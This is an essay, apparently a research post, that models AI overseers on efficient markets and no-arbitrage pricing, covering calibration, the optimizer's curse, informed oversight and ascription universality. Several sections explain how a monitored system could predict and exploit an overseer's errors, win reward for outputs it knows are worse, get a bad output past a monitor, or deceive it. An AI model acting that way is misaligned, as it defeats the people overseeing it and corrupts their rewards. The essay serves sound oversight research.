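# No-Arbitrage and Market Efficiency as Models of an Overseer That Cannot Be Outguessed

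## What it means to be unable to outguess a predictor

Developers train and monitor many AI systems by scoring their outputs. An overseer, which can be a person, a group of people or a second AI model, estimates how good an output of the monitored system is. Developers use that estimate as a reward, which shapes the system's later behaviour, or as a warning, which prompts someone to stop the system.

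The monitored system may know or work out things that the overseer does not. It may therefore be able to predict which outputs the overseer will overrate, and training by reward then favours those outputs along with the good ones. An overseer whose errors the system cannot predict does not have this weakness, though it will still make errors, some of them large. Economists have long studied a similar property of market prices. A price is also a public estimate, and many well-informed people spend their careers looking for errors in it. Finance therefore has exact definitions of a price whose errors cannot be predicted, and a long record of how close real prices come to it.

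### Relative efficiency

Eliezer Yudkowsky defines efficiency for reasoning agents in *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. An agent is efficient relative to you in some domain if you can't systematically predict any of its errors there.

Yudkowsky gives the example of a superintelligent AI that estimates the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. The estimate may not be exact, but you should not expect it to be 10% too high, because the AI could follow any reasoning that led you to expect this and would already have corrected for it. He compares the estimate to the price of a heavily traded stock. Such prices do move sharply, and in hindsight they were wrong, but he denies that anyone can reliably predict which large companies' stocks will move by 10% over the next month. He gives little weight even to a steady profit from selling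 options, since the rare, ruinous loss may simply not have happened yet.

The definition fits in one line. Let X be the quantity in question, P the overseer's estimate of it, and G the information set of some other party, meaning everything that party has observed so far, P included. The estimate is efficient relative to that party when

E[X − P | G] = 0.

The left-hand side is a conditional expectation, the probability-weighted average of the overseer's error over all the situations that the party cannot tell apart given what it has observed. For example, if the party has seen only the overseer's score for a piece of code and whether the code passed its tests, there are two groups of situations for each score, one where the code passed and one where it failed. The condition requires the overseer's overestimates and underestimates to cancel within every group, not just over all the groups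 together.

Whether an estimate is efficient depends on what information it is judged against. An estimate that is efficient relative to one party is also efficient relative to anyone who sees the estimate and only part of what that party sees, because merging groups of cases whose average error is zero gives a larger group whose average error is zero. It may not be efficient relative to someone who sees more, because splitting a group can reveal errors that had cancelled out. *Bet on Features* (2026), a work on auditing forecasts, defines calibration separately for each information structure an auditor might have, since a forecaster may know about promotions and individual stores while the auditor has a coarser view.

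The formula idealises the party, because a conditional expectation reflects every conclusion that the party's observations support. A real system may have all the relevant facts and never work out what they imply, so modelling limits on computing power requires a separate concept.

### The same condition as a bet

If a contract pays X and costs P, a buyer with information G expects a profit of E[X | G] − P, and a seller with the same information expects P − E[X | G]. If anyone can bet freely either way, a party with information G has no profitable bet exactly when P = E[X | G]. This is the efficiency condition again, so having no profitable bet is equivalent to the price having no predictable error.

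It matters that people can trade freely and either way. If they can buy but not sell, a price that everyone knows to be too high can stay there, and economists then have to distinguish a price that nobody can exploit from one that is efficient. Trading also costs money. In *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) write the expected profit on a contract as the size of the position times the gap between the event's true probability and its price, minus a "liquidity loss", the extra that a trader pays because a large order moves the price against them. An error can therefore be predictable but too small to trade on profitably.

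A good forecast can also be defined in terms of betting. *Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) describes a game in which Forecaster announces probabilities, Reality produces outcomes, and Skeptic bets at the odds implied by Forecaster's probabilities. Forecaster does badly to the extent that Skeptic gets rich.

### Accuracy and calibration

An efficient estimate can be far from the truth. If a contract pays 1 when a fair coin lands heads and 0 otherwise, a price of 0.5 is off by 0.5 every time, yet it is efficient relative to everyone who has not seen the coin land. A thermometer that always reads a tenth of a degree too high is very accurate, but anyone who knows about the error can outguess it by subtracting a tenth of a degree.

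A party can outguess a predictor without being the better judge. In an example from Gu and colleagues, an event has a true probability of 0.6, the market prices it at 0.5, and a forecaster believes 0.9. The forecaster is three times as far from the truth as the market, but still earns an expected 0.1 per contract by buying at 0.5, because it is right that the market's price is too low. In a second example, with three possible outcomes, the forecaster is closer to the truth overall but loses money, because it buys the outcome on which it disagrees most with the market, at a price of 0.10 when the true probability is 0.05. An edge, in the sense of knowledge or reasoning that predicts another party's errors, is therefore narrower than being right more often. The paper does not discuss overseers, but it seems to follow that a monitored system could be a worse judge of its own outputs than its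 overseer and still have an edge over it.

Efficiency also requires far less than omniscience. The overseer only needs to have taken into account whatever in the other party's information bears on X. A private investor may be unable to outguess a stock price, even though a company director who has seen unpublished accounts could do so easily.

People most often confuse efficiency with calibration. A predictor is calibrated if, of the claims to which it gives probability p, a share p turns out true. In the notation above, this is E[X − P | P] = 0, where X is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Calibration is thus efficiency relative to a very weak opponent, one that has seen only the overseer's number.

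Suppose an overseer gives probability 0.6 to each of 1,000 claims, and 600 of them are true, so it is perfectly calibrated. Suppose also that the monitored system can sort the claims into 500 that are true 80% of the time and 500 that are true 40% of the time. Each claim has a contract that costs 0.6, the overseer's probability, and pays 1 if the claim is true.

| Claims | Number true | System's best bet at 0.6 | Expected profit |
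|---|---|---|---|
| Better 500 | 400 | buy | 100 |
| Worse 500 | 200 | sell | 100 |
| All 1,000, unsorted | 600 | none | 0 |

The system makes 0.2 on every contract against an overseer with a perfect record. If the system submitted only claims from the worse pile, the overseer would still assign 0.6, but only 40% of the claims would be true. The overseer's good record therefore depended as much on the mix of claims as on the overseer.

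Statisticians call this error "grouping loss", which arises when a predictor gives the same score to cases with different true probabilities. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) uses a standard decomposition of a predictor's expected loss into calibration loss, grouping loss and an irreducible part due to chance. The Brier score, for example, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. If 0.8 and 0.4 are the true probabilities, the overseer's Brier score is 0.24. Calibration loss contributes nothing, chance contributes 0.20, and grouping loss contributes 0.04, the variance of 0.8 and 0.4 around 0.6. The paper gives the example of a calibrated cancer-risk score of 0.6 that combines a subgroup in which everyone has cancer with another in which 20% do.

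They also found grouping loss in pre-trained vision and language networks, notably on data unlike the training data. Because nobody observes true probabilities, they estimated the loss by dividing the cases with a given score into regions and comparing how often the event happens in each. This misses variation inside a region, so the result is only a lower bound. A search of this kind can therefore show that somebody could outguess a predictor, but not that nobody could.

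A recent experiment closely resembles the worked case. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) studied a predictor of whether Qwen3-8B, a small language model, had answered a question correctly. They had already corrected the predictor's scores topic by topic. Among computer-security questions on which it was 70–80% confident, its average confidence was 76.1% and the model was right 74.7% of the time, which looks fine. They then split the answers by whether the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers. The model was right 50.0% of the time when it had and 90.6% when it had not, but the predictor's average confidence was about 76% in both groups.

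The sample is small (the second group has 53 answers), so the exact percentages deserve little weight. But the effect also appeared across four sets of questions, where correcting for features of the reasoning as well as for topic lowered the Brier score by a further 4.5% to 15.0%. The signal came from the model's own reasoning, so a monitored system in the same position would already have it. The experiment does not show a model using that signal to its advantage, because the scores never served as a reward and the model had nothing to gain.

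Fedorova and colleagues rely on multicalibration, which requires a predictor to be calibrated within each of a list of groups that may overlap. With no groups, this is plain calibration. With a separate group for every possible input, it is full efficiency, and only the true conditional probability passes. Between these extremes, its strength depends on which groups are listed. A predictor calibrated both on medical questions and on answers with hesitant reasoning may still be badly off on medical questions answered with hesitant reasoning, unless the list includes that combination.

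Plain calibration is easy to achieve. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) points out that a forecaster who always reports an event's overall frequency can be perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding individual cases. An expert who knows more can pass a calibration test while withholding information. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) proves that, over the long run, the forecasts that pass the test are exactly the "mean-preserving contractions" of the truthful ones. The expert can replace different true probabilities with their average, for example by reporting 0.6 when the true probability is 0.8 half the time and 0.4 the other half, but cannot change the average.

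A forecaster can pass some tests of accuracy without any knowledge of the future. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) starts from the modest goal of making the average forecast match the average outcome. Its rule chooses each forecast to offset the error accumulated so far, which amounts to repeating the last outcome. After T rounds the two averages differ by at most 1/T, whatever the sequence. If the outcomes alternate 1, 0, 1, 0 and the first forecast is 0, the rule is wrong in every round, even though the averages almost match. Anyone who spotted the alternation would win every bet. Offsetting errors in finer detail yields calibration proper. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer had already shown more generally that, given any one continuous betting strategy for Skeptic, Forecaster can compute probabilities on which that strategy fails, with no assumptions about Reality.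 Withstanding one known betting strategy is therefore weak evidence of relative efficiency, which requires withstanding every bet that the other party's information could support.

### Estimates and strategies

Yudkowsky calls an agent epistemically efficient relative to you if you cannot outguess its estimates. He calls it instrumentally efficient relative to you if its strategy always does at least as well, by its own preferences, as the best strategy you can think of. If someone predicts that an instrumentally efficient agent will take one course, and you see another that seems to serve its goals better, you should conclude either that it will not take the first course or that you have misjudged one of the two.

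In chess, the clearest example, an ordinary player should treat a modern program as instrumentally efficient. When the program makes a move that looks poor, the player should conclude that the move is stronger than it looks, or that the move they expected was worse. Yudkowsky did not extend this claim to a grandmaster with hours to study the position.

Stock prices illustrate only epistemic efficiency, because a price is an estimate of what something is worth, not a choice between plans. Arbital notes that nobody knows how to spend a hundred million dollars on liquidity and get a well-traded market to design a thorium reactor that no human proposal could beat. A firm's share price often jumps when it dismisses a chief executive, because traders had known for years that keeping the executive was a mistake. The price already reflected the mistake, but the firm kept making it. Arbital's *Corporations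 vs. superintelligences* adds that prediction markets are at least an attempt to pool human knowledge about near-term events, while no known method pools human strategic skill as well. For example, a company the size of Microsoft playing Go in 2010 would have played about as well as its best individual player.

Overseers mostly need the epistemic kind. An overseer that scores a reactor design has to avoid predictable errors about the design's quality, which it can do without being able to produce a better design.

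### Reversing the roles

Yudkowsky framed this idea for people reasoning about an AI stronger than themselves, where the AI makes the estimates and the human cannot outguess them. In oversight, the overseer makes the estimates, and the AI must be unable to outguess them even though it may be the more capable of the two. Arbital's *Informed oversight* states the requirement for the case where a strong agent rewards a weaker one. If the reward is an efficient estimate of an output's true value relative to the weaker agent, then pursuing the reward is equivalent to pursuing the value from that agent's point of view.

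The reversal removes the main reason for expecting efficiency. A commenter on Arbital gave that reason as a short proof. A superintelligence would correct any bias it knew about, and it is better than humans at every task, including predicting its own remaining errors. So if humans could predict an error, the superintelligence could too, and would already have corrected it. For an overseer, the second premise is the doubtful one. The overseer would have to be at least as good as the monitored system at predicting the overseer's own mistakes. Greater general ability does not guarantee this, because the system may have chosen its output through reasoning that the overseer never carried out.

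Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, doubted that efficiency deserved much attention. In the discussion under the Arbital entry, he objected that very few arguments about superintelligence depend on it. Being efficient relative to humans roughly means being smarter than them in every way, whereas the systems people worry about are smarter in some ways, and he saw no qualitative change in the safety problem between the two cases. He thought efficiency was sufficient for many interesting phenomena but necessary for almost none of them. He added that assuming efficiency makes the safety problem easier, and that he was willing to assume something like efficiency relative to an average college graduate as a first step.

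Yudkowsky replied that we should expect efficiency from enough cognitive power, and that market prices and game-playing programs make the idea easy to grasp. He said it also gives a short answer to anyone who predicts that a powerful AI will make a mistake a human can already see, and that it distinguishes superintelligences from corporations. He conceded that people often assume efficiency when a much weaker assumption would support their conclusion.

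Christiano has the stronger argument about danger, since a system can do great harm while remaining predictably wrong about many things. But his objection concerns efficiency as a threshold for AI systems to cross. In oversight, efficiency is a requirement on the overseer, and a single gap is enough to cause trouble. He glosses efficiency as "smarter in every way", which for an overseer means keeping up with the monitored system in every respect that bears on the outputs it judges. A system that is weaker overall may still be ahead in one of them.

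## Why rewards from such an overseer would be safe, and what the argument needs

A developer who trains a system by reward wants the output with the highest reward to be the best output. Arbital's page on informed oversight gives a short argument that an efficient overseer would bring this about. It has two premises:

1. From the outputs y open to it, the system picks the one with the highest expected reward. The reward B(y) is the overseer's estimate of the output's true value U(y). If G is everything the system knows, the system maximises E[B(y) | G].
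2. The reward is efficient relative to the system for each of these outputs, so E[U(y) − B(y) | G] = 0 whatever y is.

The second premise makes E[B(y) | G] and E[U(y) | G] the same number for every y, so the same output maximises both.

This is a claim about what the system considers best. The overseer ensures only that the system makes its best effort, so a badly informed system can still pick a bad output. The first premise is also an assumption, since training by reward may produce a system that pursues something other than reward, and an efficient reward does not by itself prevent that.

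The argument still holds if the overseer makes some predictable errors. An overseer that overrates every output by five points is not efficient, but it ranks the outputs correctly, so the system picks the same output as it would under an efficient overseer. If the predictable error on each output is at most ε in either direction, the true value of the output the system picks is at most 2ε below that of the best one, because the chosen output may be overrated by ε and the best one underrated by ε. But this bound depends on the largest predictable error among all the available outputs, and a system with many outputs to choose from has many chances of finding one with a large error.

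### Two perfect Bayesians

In 2016 Christiano described a setting in which the overseer has the advantage it needs. The overseer and the system are both perfect Bayesians. Each starts with a prior, which gives a probability to every possible world, and updates it correctly on what it sees. What each can see partitions the possible worlds into cells. Each knows which of its cells contains the real world, but not which world in that cell is real. The overseer's partition is finer than the system's, meaning that every overseer cell lies inside a single system cell, so the overseer sees everything the system sees and possibly more.

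Suppose the system is in cell S, which contains several overseer cells c. In cell c the overseer pays a reward of E_B[U(y) | c], its own expectation of the output's value. The system does not know which c is the real one, so its expected reward is

Σ P_A(c | S) × E_B[U(y) | c], summed over the cells c inside S,

where P_A is the system's probability and E_B the overseer's expectation. If the two share a prior, this sum is just E[U(y) | S], because the weighted average of the averages of the parts is the average of the whole. The reward is then efficient relative to the system.

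If the system and the overseer have different priors, the sum is still an expectation of U(y), but under a "hybrid prior" that takes the probabilities of the overseer's cells from the system and the probabilities of the worlds inside each cell from the overseer. A system that maximises reward acts as if it held this hybrid prior.

Suppose a system has to repair a program and can submit either a quick patch or a full rewrite. The value of the patch depends on which server runs the program, which only the overseer will see, and on how heavy the traffic will be, which neither party sees.

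| World | Value of patch | Value of rewrite | Reward for patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| New server, light traffic | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| New server, heavy traffic | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Old server, light traffic | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Old server, heavy traffic | 8 | 4 | 8 |

Both parties are initially 80% sure of the new server and think heavy traffic is 50% likely on either server. The system's expected reward for the patch is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 8 = 5.6, which is also the patch's expected true value. The system correctly decides to submit the patch.

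Now suppose the system's prior for heavy traffic is 90%, while the overseer's stays at 50%. The system then values the patch at only 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4, less than the rewrite. It submits the patch anyway, because the overseer's opinion about traffic determines the reward, and the expected reward for the patch is still 5.6. The reward is therefore not efficient relative to this system. Whether that is bad depends on whose opinion about traffic is better. Neither party has seen any evidence about traffic, and developers may well prefer the overseer's opinion, particularly if they share it.

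The outcome is much worse when the system knows something the overseer does not. If both start from the shared prior again but only the system learns that traffic will be heavy, the patch is worth 1.6 on average and the rewrite 4. The patch still earns an expected reward of 5.6, so the system gets the most reward by submitting it, even though it knows the rewrite is better.

Scott Emmons, an AI safety researcher, described a measure of this effect in the AXRP podcast episode *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (2024), for systems trained on feedback from a human who sees only part of what happens. It compares how much the human overestimates what is going on under the system's policy with how much the same human would overestimate it under the policy that is best by human preferences. In the example, the best policy submits the rewrite when traffic will be heavy, and the overseer scores the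 rewrite correctly. The reward-seeking policy submits the patch, which the overseer overrates by 4 on average. Such an increase in overestimation is one of the two conditions for what Emmons calls "deceptive inflation".

### The cost of selection

An overseer can be unbiased on every possible output and still overrate the ones it judges, because the system chooses them. Suppose a system has 1,000 possible outputs, and the overseer's errors on them are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation s. The expected error on a randomly drawn output is zero. But if the system can see the errors and picks the output with the largest positive error, the overseer overrates that output by about 3.2s on average.

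The figure comes from the distribution of the largest of n errors. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) shows that if F(v) is the probability that one error is below v, then F(v)ⁿ is the probability that all n are. The average maximum grows quickly at first and then slowly, from 0.85s for three outputs to 1.54s for ten. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives about 2s for thirty.

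A system does not need to see the errors to benefit from them. Picking the output with the highest score is enough, since high scores are partly the result of lucky errors. James Smith and Robert Winkler, who study decision analysis, named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. They had in mind a manager who estimates the value of several projects, chooses the one with the highest estimate, and is disappointed on average even though every single estimate was unbiased. The proof is short. Let y* be the output with the highest score and y′ the one that is truly best. Then

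B(y*) − U(y*) ≥ B(y*) − U(y′) ≥ B(y′) − U(y′).

The first step holds because y′ is at least as good as y*, and the second because y* scores at least as high as y′. The last expression averages zero because the scores don't affect which output is truly best. So the overestimate on the chosen output averages zero or more.

The size of the overestimate depends on how far the outputs differ in true value. When three options are equally good, the average overestimate is 0.85 standard deviations. It falls to 0.54 when their true values are one standard deviation apart, and to 0.07 when they are three apart. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives these figures. The original paper gave 0.22 and 0.00 for the last two because of a simulation error, and so greatly understated the overestimate.

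If the true values of the 1,000 outputs are normally distributed, like the overseer's errors, and vary as much, the highest-scoring output is about 2.3s better than a typical one and overrated by another 2.3s. Rewarding it still pushes the system towards good work, but half of the apparent gain is error.

Errors that all the outputs share do less harm. Smith and Winkler consider two equally good options, each with an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same fixed amount. If the two errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the higher estimate is too high on average. If the two errors are always the same, the average error on the chosen option is zero. Likewise, the system can't raise its reward by seeking larger errors from the overseer that overrates everything by five points.

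Smith and Winkler recommend treating the estimates sceptically. The manager uses Bayes' rule to combine each estimate with a prior expectation about how good such projects usually are, which gives the expected true value. In the example with equal variation, this moves each score halfway to the average, and the highest adjusted score is then correct on average. Ben-Haim asks where the manager would get the necessary probabilities.

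The remedy has another limit for oversight, because it only makes the scores calibrated. A system that also knows the true values can look for the output with the largest remaining error. Out of 1,000 outputs, that one would be about 2.3s worse than average, and its adjusted score would typically be unremarkable. Such an output would be useful to a system that had some reason to get a bad output past a monitor.

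### Thoughts that the overseer has not had

Unlike a perfect Bayesian, a real overseer does not know every logical consequence of what it sees. Arbital gives examples in which a system outguesses an overseer smarter than itself.

The first is a Sudoku with many solutions. The system has to hand in a partly filled grid that can be completed, so it solves the puzzle and hands in part of its answer. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but most of the solutions it finds do not match the system's grid, so it cannot tell whether that grid can be completed.

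The second example uses a one-way function, such as SHA-256, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The system must submit a string that the function produces from some input beginning with 111, which it can do by choosing such an input and computing the string. The overseer sees only the string and has no practical way to tell whether it came from such an input.

The overseer and the system both see the string, which is enough to determine whether it is good, so a perfect Bayesian would know the answer. Suppose half of the strings that the system submits are good, and the overseer scores every string 0.5. These scores are calibrated, but the system knows whether each score is too high or too low. The system also has no incentive to do the task, since a random string gets the same reward as a good one.

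A commenter on the page observed that in both examples the system can justify its answer, by handing over the full Sudoku solution or the original input, and that it is easy to reward it for doing so. The reverse task is harder, where a string is good only if no short input beginning with 111 produces it and the intended method is to pick a string at random. A system that follows this method has no short proof that its string is good, although one that cheated would have a short proof that its string is bad. Checking outputs for concealed messages raises the same difficulty. The commenter expected realistic cases to involve many arguments on both sides, so the system would have to be induced to reveal the arguments against its own output. But because the system also chooses the output, rewarding it for these arguments would lead it to favour outputs that have many arguments against them.

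Arbital discusses letting the overseer see the system's thoughts as well as its output. The overseer could then use all the information the system has, which would make the reward efficient again. But the overseer would have to understand how the system thinks, and the page calls for a solution that makes weaker assumptions about that understanding.

### Three requirements

For the reward argument to work, then, the overseer's errors must be unpredictable to the system

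1. on average,
2. on the outputs that the system itself selects, and
3. after the system has reasoned in ways that the overseer has not.

All three requirements follow from the second premise, provided that it covers every available output and that G includes the system's conclusions as well as its observations. Separating them is useful because an overseer can meet one and fail the next. Developers can test the first by checking a random sample of outputs, but the overseer with 1,000 independent errors passes that test and fails the second requirement. The two Bayesians with a shared prior meet all three, but the third only because a perfect Bayesian has no reasoning left to do.

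Developers cannot check the full condition directly, since they would need to know everything the system knows. Other theories instead compare what two parties know to determine when it is safe to rely on one of them.

### Better information does not prevent outguessing

The statistician David Blackwell compared sources of information, which he called experiments, in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951). He later removed a restriction to finitely many outcomes in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953). *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states his result as three equivalent conditions for one source to be better than another. First, adding random noise to the better source reproduces the worse one, which is then called a "garbling" of the better. Second, every decision strategy available with the worse source is also available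 with the better. Third, every Bayesian decision-maker, whatever their prior and whatever is at stake, likes the better source at least as much.

The ordering is partial, so many pairs of sources have no ranking, such as two experts who each know something the other does not. When the overseer's and the system's sources can be ranked, it seems natural to require that everyone prefer the overseer's. But this requirement does not stop the system from predicting the overseer's errors.

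Suppose half of all outputs are good. The overseer has a test that is right 90% of the time, and the system has a test that is right 70% of the time. Flipping a quarter of the overseer's results at random would also give a test that is right 70% of the time, so the system's test is a garbling of the overseer's, and everyone should prefer the overseer's. Now suppose the two tests make their mistakes independently. When the overseer's result is "good" and the system's is "bad", the output is good only 79% of the time (0.27 out of 0.34), but the overseer, who has seen only its own result, estimates 90%. So the system can predict that the overseer's estimate is too high, even though the system's test is worse.

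The lecture text *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) notes that if one source is a garbling of another, someone could generate the two so that the worse one adds no information once you know the better one. Two actual sources need not be related in this way. If the system's result were a noisy copy of the overseer's, the system would have no advantage over the overseer. The overseer therefore needs to have taken in the system's own evidence, even if it has a better instrument.

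### Letting the expert decide

Philosophers have studied a form of reliance that does not require copying an expert's numbers. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, ask when you should defer to an expert who may be "modest", meaning less than certain that their own opinions are the ones to defer to. Their answer is that you defer to an expert if, for any decision, you would rather let the expert make it than make it yourself. They prove that this is equivalent to "total trust", which requires, for every quantity X and every number t,

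E_π[X | E(X) ≥ t] ≥ t.

Here π stands for your own probabilities, and E(X) for the expert's estimate of X, whatever it turns out to be. If you learn that the expert's estimate is at least t, your own estimate should also be at least t.

Suppose you consider two possible worlds, a and b, equally likely. In world a the expert is 90% confident of a, and in world b the expert is 80% confident of b. Learning that the expert leans towards a would make you certain of a, so you would not adopt the expert's 90%, but you would still gladly let the expert bet for you. *Local Trust* makes the same point with an adviser, Alice, who is somewhat overconfident when she says 75% but still makes better decisions than you would.

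Total trust also implies that if you learn the expert rates X at least as high as Y, you should expect X to be at least as good as Y. This looks very much like the reward argument. If a system totally trusts its overseer and knows which output the overseer will score highest, it must expect that output to be the best. This holds even if the overseer's errors are predictable.

Dorst and colleagues do not discuss rewards, but a detail in their paper shows a gap in this version of the argument. In the two-world example, your own confidence in a is 0.5, but you expect the expert's confidence in a to be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. Suppose a system in your position can choose between an output worth 1 in world a and nothing in world b, and another worth 0.52 in both. It expects a reward of 0.55 for the first and 0.52 for the second, so it picks the first, even though it expects that output to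 be worth only 0.5. Total trust is enough for a system that knows how the overseer will score its outputs, but a system that has to guess the scores needs the stronger condition of efficiency.

It is also not enough for an expert's confidence to match yours on average. The paper describes an "anti-expert" who is 80% confident of b in world a and 80% confident of a in world b. If you consider the two worlds equally likely, you expect the expert's confidence in a to average 0.5, the same as your own, but the expert favors the wrong world in both cases.

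### Dominance

Christiano compares the overseer with the system directly. In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019) he uses three sets of beliefs: E₁ for the party you might rely on, E₂ for its rival, and E for the vantage point from which you judge them. From that vantage point, E₁ dominates E₂ if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple property Φ of the two sets of beliefs,

E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)].

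If the overseer dominates the system from your vantage point, and you learn that the overseer values an output at 7 and the system values it at 3, you should expect the true value to be 7, regardless of the system's opinion. When X is the output's true value U(y) and E₁[X] is its reward B(y), the formula becomes E[U(y) − B(y) | Φ] = 0. This is the efficiency condition with G replaced by Φ, facts about what the two parties believe. The overseer with the 90% test does not dominate the system with the 70% test, because someone who heard conflicting results from the two tests would settle on 79%, not the overseer's 90%.

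Christiano first considered requiring the better-informed party to be more accurate about every quantity. Nobody could meet that standard, because even learning a true fact will move some estimates in the wrong direction.

In the comments he gave two examples of what dominance would rule out. If a system proposes a computer design with a backdoor that an attacker could use, the overseer will know about the backdoor. If a proposal exploits a predictable flaw in the overseer's reasoning, such as too much optimism about some kinds of activity, the overseer will know about that too. A commenter compared the first case to Yudkowsky's instrumental efficiency and the second to his epistemic efficiency.

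A system may also know things it does not say. Christiano therefore asks the overseer to dominate every set of beliefs that someone could reasonably ascribe to the system. For example, if we assume that a chess program is trying to win, we can infer from its moves which lines of play it expects to win. No single overseer could dominate every computation, since some computation will always have more sophisticated beliefs. So Christiano defines a family of overseers in which each overseer, A[C], grows with the computation C it oversees. The family is "ascription universal" if A[C] dominates C for every C. He hopes that A[C] needs to be only slightly more powerful than C. In the practical version, the overseer may also use C itself as a hint, for instance by sharing a neural network's weights and activations throughout its training.

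### How far dominance can be relied on

Dominance depends on who is judging. An overseer has to know everything the judge knows, or the judge would sometimes correct it. Christiano says that a debate he judges may be universal from his perspective, but a debate Alice judges can be only if he believes that Alice knows everything he knows. A commenter gave an extreme example in which the judge has just thought of a random number, so no overseer can match the judge's belief about it. Christiano regards this dependence as a defect of the definition and hopes for a better one, but says that would require a direct account of justified belief, which philosophers have long sought without enough success.

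Christiano also defends the subjective version. People worry about AI because they expect something bad to happen, and if they judge that the overseer dominates the system, they no longer expect the system's tricks to succeed. Bad things might still happen, but nobody would have a particular reason to predict them. This defence is good when the judge is well informed, but weaker when the judge knows little about the relevant subject. Christiano partly concedes this in the comments, where he imagines an AI that looks safe to someone who knows little chemistry. He accepts that the AI might cause a disaster that a chemist would have foreseen, but he would still expect no safety problem overall.

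The definition depends heavily on the word "reasonable", which Christiano calls the biggest source of informality. His guiding idea is that the method of interpretation must not do the hard work itself. For example, a program that answers "yes" to everything does not thereby know any theorems. A commenter objected that no one can read an agent's beliefs off its outputs without making assumptions about how it is irrational. Christiano replied to related questions that he does not need to find a system's real beliefs, because the overseer has to dominate the beliefs that any reasonable method produces. Arbitrarily ascribed beliefs are easy to dominate, so the hard cases are those where the system's own work has made its beliefs accurate.

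Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, found a case that this reply does not cover. In *Nuances with ascription universality* (2019), he imagines a deceptive system and a lookup table that contains all of its answers. The table gives the same harmful outputs without any thinking, so it may have no hidden beliefs to ascribe, and an overseer could easily dominate it. Hubinger thinks training could produce something similar in practice, for example when a powerful system trains a simpler one to imitate it. A developer might make every part of the finished system transparent and still miss the reasoning that produced it.

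Christiano agreed in a comment that the table is easy to dominate, and said that the overseer should have to dominate the process that produced it. His original post takes the same approach to selection. Someone who searches through enough computations may find one that happens to trick the overseer, so he applies the definition to the whole process, including the search. This deals with the second requirement in principle, but it makes the overseer's task much larger. Training a neural network is itself a search through a vast number of candidates, and the overseer would have to know whatever was learned through that search.

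The hardest cases for Christiano are methods that work well for reasons no one can explain. He describes a forecasting program that fills in a large table of numbers under certain constraints and uses one entry as its prediction. The overseer can learn from experience that the predictions are good, but to dominate the program it must also work out what all the other entries mean and whether to trust them. He thinks a careful Bayesian could probably do this by searching for an interpretation that explains both the constraints and the program's success, but he calls the discussion very speculative. He also judges that none of the practical overseers he lists would plausibly be universal without further mechanisms.

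*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a later programme in which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) would follow a network through its training. For this, ARC still needs, among other things, methods that estimate how a network behaves from its weights, without running it on sample inputs. It also needs tools that identify structure as training adds it to the weights, and turn that structure into advice for the estimates.

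## No-arbitrage: consistency without knowledge

People who know nothing about the outputs can spot some errors in an overseer's estimates, because the estimates contradict each other. The corresponding flaw in prices allows what economists call an arbitrage, a set of trades that costs nothing, cannot lose money and may make some. Walter Schachermayer, in *The Notion of Arbitrage and Free Lunch in Mathematical Finance*, gives the example of a dollar that costs one euro in New York and 0.999 euros in Paris. Traders would buy as many dollars as they could in Paris and sell them in New York, until the gap was too small to cover their trading costs.

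The exact definition is simplest for a market with one trading date, one payment date and finitely many possible outcomes. Let p_i be today's price of asset i, and M_ij the amount it pays in outcome j. A trader who buys b_i units of each asset, with a negative number for a sale, gains

Σ_i b_i (M_ij − p_i)

in outcome j. This formula assumes that traders can borrow at zero interest, so they need no money of their own. With a positive interest rate, the payments have to be discounted first. The trades are an arbitrage if the gain is at least zero in every outcome and above zero in at least one.

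Suppose three candidates stand for an office and exactly one will win. A contract on each candidate pays 1 if that candidate wins, and the three contracts cost 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. A trader with no opinion about the candidates can sell one of each contract, collect 1.2, pay out 1 whoever wins, and keep 0.2.

### The fundamental theorem

The first fundamental theorem of asset pricing identifies the prices that allow no arbitrage. In the finite market, there is no arbitrage if and only if some probability distribution Q gives every possible outcome a probability above zero and makes every price equal to the asset's expected payment:

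p_i = Σ_j Q_j M_ij.

Q can differ from the real probabilities as long as the same outcomes are possible under both. No Q fits the candidates' prices because the three winning probabilities would have to add up to 1.2.

One half of the proof shows that if Q exists, there is no arbitrage. Under Q, every set of trades has an expected gain of zero, but an arbitrage would have a positive expected gain because it never loses and sometimes gains.

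The other half uses geometry. Each set of trades can be represented as a point whose coordinates are its gains in outcomes 1 to m. Traders can combine, enlarge and reverse their trades, so these points form a flat surface through the origin, such as a line or a plane. Let S be the set of all points whose coordinates are zero or more and add up to 1. If there is no arbitrage, the surface does not touch S. The separating-hyperplane theorem then gives a vector q whose product with any point in S is greater than its product with any point on the surface. The product must be zero everywhere on the surface, because otherwise traders could make it arbitrarily large by enlarging a trade, reversing it first if necessary. So q has a positive product with every point in S, including the corners, where one coordinate is 1 and the others are 0. Every coordinate of q is therefore positive, and dividing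 q by the sum of its coordinates gives Q.

Michael Harrison and David Kreps developed the link between arbitrage and such distributions in 1979. In 1981, Harrison and Stanley Pliska proved the finite theorem for any number of trading dates.

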